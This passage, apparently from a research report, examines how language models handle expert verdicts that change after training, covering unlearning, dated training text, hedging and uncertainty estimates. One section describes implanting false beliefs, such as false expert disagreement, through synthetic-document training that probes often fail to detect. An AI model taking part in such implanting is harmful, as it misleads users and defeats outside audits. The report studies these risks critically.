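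One of their methods, gradient difference, updates the weights θ like this:

new θ = θ − η × w_r × ∇L_retain + η × w_f × ∇L_forget

L is the penalty for predicting an answer badly, and η, w_r and w_f control the size of each step. The update makes the model worse at the unwanted answers and better at related material it should keep. The other main method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of the unwanted answers compared with the original model. The version in the table also trains on the material to keep. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

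| Model | Method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | None | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | NPO | 62.8 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

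Paul and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly suppress particular answers and leave the claim in the model. With gradient difference, for example, OLMo's score fell by 43 points on the questions used for unlearning but by only 6 on the others. Paul and colleagues saw a similar pattern with claims from computer science and medical papers.

Llama with NPO is a clear exception. Its score collapsed on both sets, and it lost nearly 14 points on general knowledge. Guessing would get more than a third of such questions right, so a score of 12.8% is too low for a model that has simply forgotten. Llama had apparently learned to give wrong answers or had stopped giving usable ones. In examples from the computer science papers, the researchers count a switch from "true" to "false" as successful forgetting.

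Neither result would help with a disputed question. A developer who wanted a model to stop calling the lab-leak hypothesis debunked might get one that still gave that answer when users worded the question differently, or one that gave the opposite one. Even perfect forgetting has a drawback, because a model that has forgotten a retracted study's claim can't tell users who ask about the study that it was retracted.

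### Dating old text or deleting it

Before training a new model, a developer could delete pages that state the old verdict. But a filter for phrases like "lab-leak conspiracy theory" would also remove articles about how opinion changed and pages from 2020 that rightly rejected the bioweapon story. Even a perfect filter would leave the model unable to explain why Facebook once removed posts saying the virus was man-made, or why a user remembers the theory as debunked.

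Adding dates to the training text keeps that history. In "Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" (2022), Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues put the year in front of each news article during training. Their models recalled facts from the training period better than models trained on undated text, and their predictions about later years were better calibrated. A model trained this way on the debunked claim in the invented example could learn both verdicts and give the later one when the prompt includes the later date. The study covered changing facts, such as which team an athlete plays for, so it is a guess that the method would also work for contested status.

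Pages are hard to date accurately because a crawler records when it collected a page, which can be years after someone wrote it. Most addresses in a recent crawl had been crawled before, so labelling pages by crawl date would mark many old verdicts as new. Dating pages still seems better than deleting them, because a wrong date only weakens the correction, while deleting a page also removes everything else the model could have learned from it.

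### Who decides the status

Training on synthetic documents works whether or not the new verdict is justified, and researchers developed the method largely by implanting claims they knew to be false. Plausible claims are the easiest to implant, and "experts disagree about this" is plausible for almost any question. The procedure that taught a model about the real dispute over fluoride could therefore also teach it, falsely, that specialists disagree about whether vaccines cause autism.

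Outsiders might not be able to detect the change. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true from false. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all the invented events dated after the model's cutoff and three of the five dated before it. A change of status since the cutoff would look much like those events.

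A developer can also influence how a model treats many contested questions at once. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' written rules before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents discussed. Documents about when a question deserves balance might similarly affect how a model treats every dispute, including ones that nobody listed.

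As a safeguard, developers could keep changes of status out of the weights. They could instead publish a dated list of the changes, naming the group whose view has changed and the reason, and supply the relevant entries in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) suggests a way to make a model take such entries seriously, which is to train it on documents that each appear alongside a block of facts they assume to be true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave way under push-back more easily than models with the facts trained in. For contested status that is partly an advantage, because a user with newer evidence could still correct the model, but a persistent user without evidence could also change its answer.

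## Can a model allow for changes it cannot know about by stating uncertainty?

Developers can't train a model on a change that hasn't happened yet, and chatbots don't search on every question. A model will therefore sometimes have to answer when it can't tell whether its verdict still stands, but it can word the answer to allow for a change.

A model can allow for changes after its training cutoff by adding a general warning that its information may be out of date, or by dating the verdict, as in "as of early 2025, most virologists favoured an animal origin". It could also describe the evidence and who holds which view, or state a lower confidence based on how often verdicts of that kind change.

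The table applies each of these to two questions. The replies are invented examples of what a model with a mid-2020 training cutoff might tell a user in mid-2026.

| Way of answering | Was COVID-19 a lab leak? | What shape is the Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "My information may be out of date, but that is a debunked conspiracy theory." | "My information may be out of date, but the Earth is round." |
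| Dated statement | "As of mid-2020, most scientists who had commented publicly rejected a laboratory origin." | "As of mid-2020, scientists agreed that the Earth is round." |
| Evidence and who holds which view | "Virologists who have published on the genome see no sign of engineering and favour an animal source. Nobody has found the animal." | "Satellite photographs show a round Earth. Scientists agree that it is round, though some groups claim it is flat." |
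| Lowered confidence | "There is a 47% chance that scientists still reject a laboratory origin." | "There is a 47% chance that scientists still think the Earth is round." |

The general warning is the easiest to add and the least useful. It leaves the false statement about the lab leak in place, and a user who sees the same warning on both answers can't tell which one to check. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 firm verdicts had come into dispute. If all 1,000 carry a warning, each has a 2% chance of having changed, which the user could have assumed without the warning. The selective rule in that example flagged 16 changed verdicts and 98 unchanged ones, so a flagged verdict has a 14% chance of having changed.

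A dated statement stays true after opinion changes, and the user can see how old it is. But the date has to be the model's effective cutoff for that subject, which may be earlier than its official one. If the official cutoff were September 2021 and the model's view of the lab leak came mostly from text written in 2020, it might say "as of September 2021, scientists considered this debunked", which is false. Dating a settled claim, such as that the Earth is round, does some harm, because a reader may wonder what has happened since.

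Evidence often goes out of date more slowly than the verdict people drew from it. The 2020 argument from the genome was much the same in 2026, and a careful reader could notice that it has little bearing on whether an unaltered virus came from a laboratory. The list of who believes what does go out of date, so it needs a date too. A model from 2020 would have left out the intelligence agencies that later favoured a laboratory origin. Models may also be bad at this kind of answer, since those Liu and colleagues tested often seemed to miss conflicts between their sources. On a settled question such as the shape of the Earth, giving space to the people who disagree starts to look like false balance.

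### Lowering confidence by a known rate

The 47% in the table comes from a standard formula. If verdicts of some kind change at a steady rate of r a year, the chance that one still stands after t years is:

P(still stands) = e^(−rt)

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* found that the median medical review lasted 5.5 years before showing a sign that it needed updating. If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, that rate is ln 2 / 5.5, or about 0.126 per year, and the chance that a verdict still stands is 78% after two years and 47% after six. The study's margin of error for the median runs from 4.6 to 7.6 years, so the two-year figure could be from 74% to 83%.

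The formula fits the study's two-year figure well but underestimates the one-year figure. It predicts a sign for 12% of reviews within one year, while the study found one for 15%, partly because some reviews were already out of date when they were published. The shares are lower when counted from the end of the reviewers' literature search instead of from publication, at 4% within one year and 11% within two. A review seems fairly unlikely to go out of date just after the search, and becomes more likely to as new studies come in.

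The formula is about whether specialists still hold a verdict, and a model shouldn't automatically apply the same discount to its own best guess. Suppose a model has weighed the evidence properly and assigns a 90% probability to an animal origin, with an 80% chance that new evidence will raise this to 98% and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 58%. The weighted average is still 90%. A well-judged probability already allows for evidence that hasn't arrived, so the passage of time alone is no reason to reduce it. The model does need to reduce its confidence in a flat statement such as "scientists have rejected this", because that describes people's opinions on a particular date.

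### Where the calculation breaks down

Rates vary widely between fields. In areas where researchers publish a lot, reviews may stay current for a median of just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. That would leave about 63% of them current after two years. The paper's example is a review of animal studies of nerve pain, for which a new search three years later found 11,000 publications to screen.

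An average rate can mislead even within a field. Suppose half of a field's verdicts change at a rate of 0.25 a year and the other half never change. After ten years, 54% of the verdicts would still stand, but applying the average rate of 0.125 to all of them would predict only 29%. The prediction is too low because most of the verdicts that can change do so early, so the rate of change falls over time.

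The biggest problem is deciding what counts as a change. When a review needs updating, its conclusion is usually not wrong. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* cites estimates that only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews change the results and conclusions, whereas *Facts Fade Fast* found that the verdict changed for 33% of re-reviewed questions. These figures are based on different definitions of a change, and some of the questions in *Facts Fade Fast* may have gone through several updates.

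Converting these shares into yearly rates requires the time between updates. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* gives a median of 57 months for treatment reviews that Cochrane had updated at least once. The table makes the rough assumption that each share built up over 57 months.

| What counts as a change | Rate per year | Still stands after two years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
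| A sign that the review needs updating | 0.126 | 78% | 47% |
| Any change of verdict (33%) | 0.085 | 84% | 60% |
| Changed results and conclusions, high estimate (9%) | 0.020 | 96% | 89% |
| Supported to refuted, or the reverse (7%) | 0.016 | 97% | 91% |
| Changed results and conclusions, low estimate (3%) | 0.006 | 99% | 96% |

So the same formula gives a six-year-old medical verdict a chance of between 47% and 96% of still holding. Cochrane had never updated 63% of its 8,141 reviews of treatments, and the rate for those is unknown. There is no rate for the lab leak, because the dismissal of the hypothesis was a single verdict about one virus, which lasted about fifteen months. The estimate would depend on whether that verdict was classed with medical reviews or with verdicts on conspiracy theories.

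One piece of information that could help a model choose is how much the original studies disagreed. In the 2007 study, reviews whose original studies had given inconsistent results went out of date at about twice the rate of the others. A model can often tell from its training text whether the evidence behind a verdict was consistent.

A model can also use a verdict's age to estimate how likely it is to last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for things observed at a random moment in their existence. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least t more is T / (T + t). People have accepted a round Earth for over 2,000 years, so the rule gives a 99.7% chance that they will still accept it in six years. In mid-2020, the scientific dismissal of the lab leak was about four months old, so the rule gives it a 5% chance of lasting six more years.

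This separates the two questions very well, but age alone is a crude guide. In July 2012 two groups showed that the Mono Lake bacterium needs phosphate. Four months later, Gott's rule would have given that verdict the same 5% chance, yet it still stands. The difference is that experiments had settled the bacterium's needs, while hardly anyone had been able to investigate a laboratory in Wuhan. To use a verdict's age, a model also has to judge the evidence behind the verdict.

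### Knowing how much time has passed

Every version of the calculation needs t, and models don't reliably report when their knowledge ends. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave its cutoff as September 2021, while Pęzik and colleagues measured it as September 2023 and OpenAI had declared a date in mid-2024. At a rate of 0.126, the calculated chance that a verdict still stands in September 2026 would be 53% using the 2021 date, 69% using the 2023 date and roughly 75% using the 2024 date.

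The other end of the interval is today's date, which a model can't learn from its training text but developers can put in the system prompt. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 gave the current date and asked Claude to answer as a highly informed person from January 2025 would if talking to someone today. January was two months before the model's published training cutoff. That margin makes some allowance for thin coverage of the last weeks before the cutoff, but it is far too short for a verdict like the one on the lab leak, where older text can outweigh newer text for years.

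### Do models hedge in the right places?

A model that hedges well would hedge more often on contested questions than on settled ones. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only on contested questions. Their system searched for kinds of contested question on which more than a third of the model's answers contained no hedging words. They chose a third because they expected a well-calibrated model to hedge on such questions at least 67% of the time.

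Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ran the search. It proposed a kind of question, wrote 20 examples and counted the unhedged answers. The instructions suggested topics such as whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies. A statistical test then gave a p-value, meaning the probability of a result at least that extreme if the model's true rate were only a third. The system turned each p-value into a score:

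score = κ × p^(κ − 1)

κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5, and the scores from two such batches in a row multiply to 25. At the end, the system kept only the patterns whose scores were high enough given how many it had tried, because a search through enough topics would otherwise turn up some patterns by luck.

The system reported about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up when each was tested on 100 new questions. GPT-4o mini therefore failed to hedge on quite a few kinds of contested question. Asking the model itself where it failed to hedge produced 7.5 suggestions per run, of which fewer than one held up. When an agent read the model's answers and adapted its questions, about 6 out of 7.5 held up. This makes it doubtful that a model can identify which of its own verdicts need a warning, though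 newer models may do better.

The test has two weaknesses as a guide to contested status. First, it counts words from a list. The reply "most virologists favour an animal source and three US agencies favour a laboratory" describes a dispute accurately but might contain none of the listed words, while "This may be out of date, but it is a conspiracy theory" would probably pass. Second, Gemini classified which questions were contested, so the test would tend to miss disputes that arose after Gemini's training.

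TempoMed-Bench tests a cruder kind of caution by including "I don't know" as an option in its questions about changed medical advice. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose it 37% of the time, GPT-5 2.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 never. The last two columns of the table show scores that add one point for each correct answer and subtract either one or three points for each wrong one. "I don't know" and unusable answers count as zero.

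| Model | "I don't know" | Current advice | Superseded or invented advice | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | If an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 45% | 9% | 36 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 71% | 18% | 53 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 71% | 20% | 51 | 11 |

GPT-4o gave superseded or invented advice about half as often as GPT-5, but it also gave far fewer correct answers. Among the questions each model answered, GPT-4o gave the current advice 83% of the time and GPT-5 80%. The gap would probably be larger if GPT-4o had mainly declined questions it would have got wrong, though it could also be small because GPT-4o had learned less of the current advice. Declining more questions, as GPT-4o did, is better only if bad advice does at least three times as much harm as good advice does good, which is sometimes true in medicine.

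How often a model selects "I don't know" seems to depend at least as much on how developers trained it as on what it knows. Google's MedGemma 27B selected that option 24% of the time, and the smaller MedGemma 4B almost never did. Every question in the benchmark concerns advice that has changed, so these figures can't show whether a model selects "I don't know" more often for changed advice than for advice that has stayed the same.

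Ordinary testing may discourage models from stating uncertainty. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. They proposed telling the model, in each question, the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one and 75% for a penalty of three.

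A model can only follow such a rule if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 75% of the time when it is 75% sure. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the pretrained model was close to this on multiple-choice exam questions, and that later fine-tuning made its calibration worse. Even a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident if verdicts change after its cutoff. Suppose a model says it is 95% sure of each verdict and is correct on about 95% of them at its cutoff. If a tenth of the verdicts then change, it will be correct on roughly 86% but still say it is 95% sure.

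### A legal demand for uncertainty

The US government requires the language models it buys to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", according to the White House text of Executive Order 14319. President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued them on 11 December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the clause about uncertainty word for word. The seven-page memo relies mainly on transparency requirements for the models that agencies buy, as Kraus (2025) explains in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies,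 according to Government Executive (2025). In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to put the executive order's principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models.

Critics doubted that the rules would change much. An analysis in Lawfare objected that companies may evaluate their own models and that the administration gives existing contracts a "free pass". Government Executive reported that the memo does prompt agencies to review and modify existing contracts, so the disagreement may be about how firmly anyone will enforce the rules.

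Putting the clause into a contract doesn't tell a model when to apply it. Reliable information on the lab leak is incomplete and contradictory. A model that followed the clause would neither call the hypothesis debunked nor present a leak as the virus's true origin, as the White House's own web page does. Text from 2020 contains little of that contradiction, so a model trained on it could dismiss the hypothesis in good faith.

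The word "reliable" also causes the opposite problem. If a company treats the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism as reliable, its model will have to report a contradiction and give users false balance. To avoid this, a company could attach a general warning to every answer, which might satisfy a buyer but would help users very little.

### The case for plain verdicts

Most verdicts don't change while a model is in use. By the narrower counts above, 96% to 99% of medical conclusions would still stand after two years. A model that stated 1,000 of these conclusions without hedging would be out of date on 10 to 40, and a reader who acted on all of them would do well.

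Unnecessary hedges also mislead people. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism and hears that "as of early 2025, most experts thought not" may reasonably conclude that experts are changing their minds. Campaigners have long known that such an impression is useful, and in 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". A chatbot that hedges every answer creates some of the same doubt.

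Plain statements are also easier to correct. If a chatbot calls the lab leak theory debunked, a user who has read about the CIA's judgement can challenge it. An answer that says only that the matter is complex gives the user nothing to challenge, and testers will find it hard to show that it was wrong.

These are good reasons to answer plainly, but they apply better to the facts than to claims about who agrees. A model can say plainly that the virus probably came from an animal without calling anyone a conspiracy theorist. Leaving out that label would have avoided the worst of the model's mistake about the lab leak without adding caveats to its answers on vaccines or the shape of the Earth.

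Stating uncertainty isn't enough when a user asks directly whether the lab-leak theory has been debunked, because the question is about the theory's status. The model has to say who rejected the theory and when. A dated statement is the safest reply, as long as the date comes from the text where the model learned the verdict, not from its official training cutoff.
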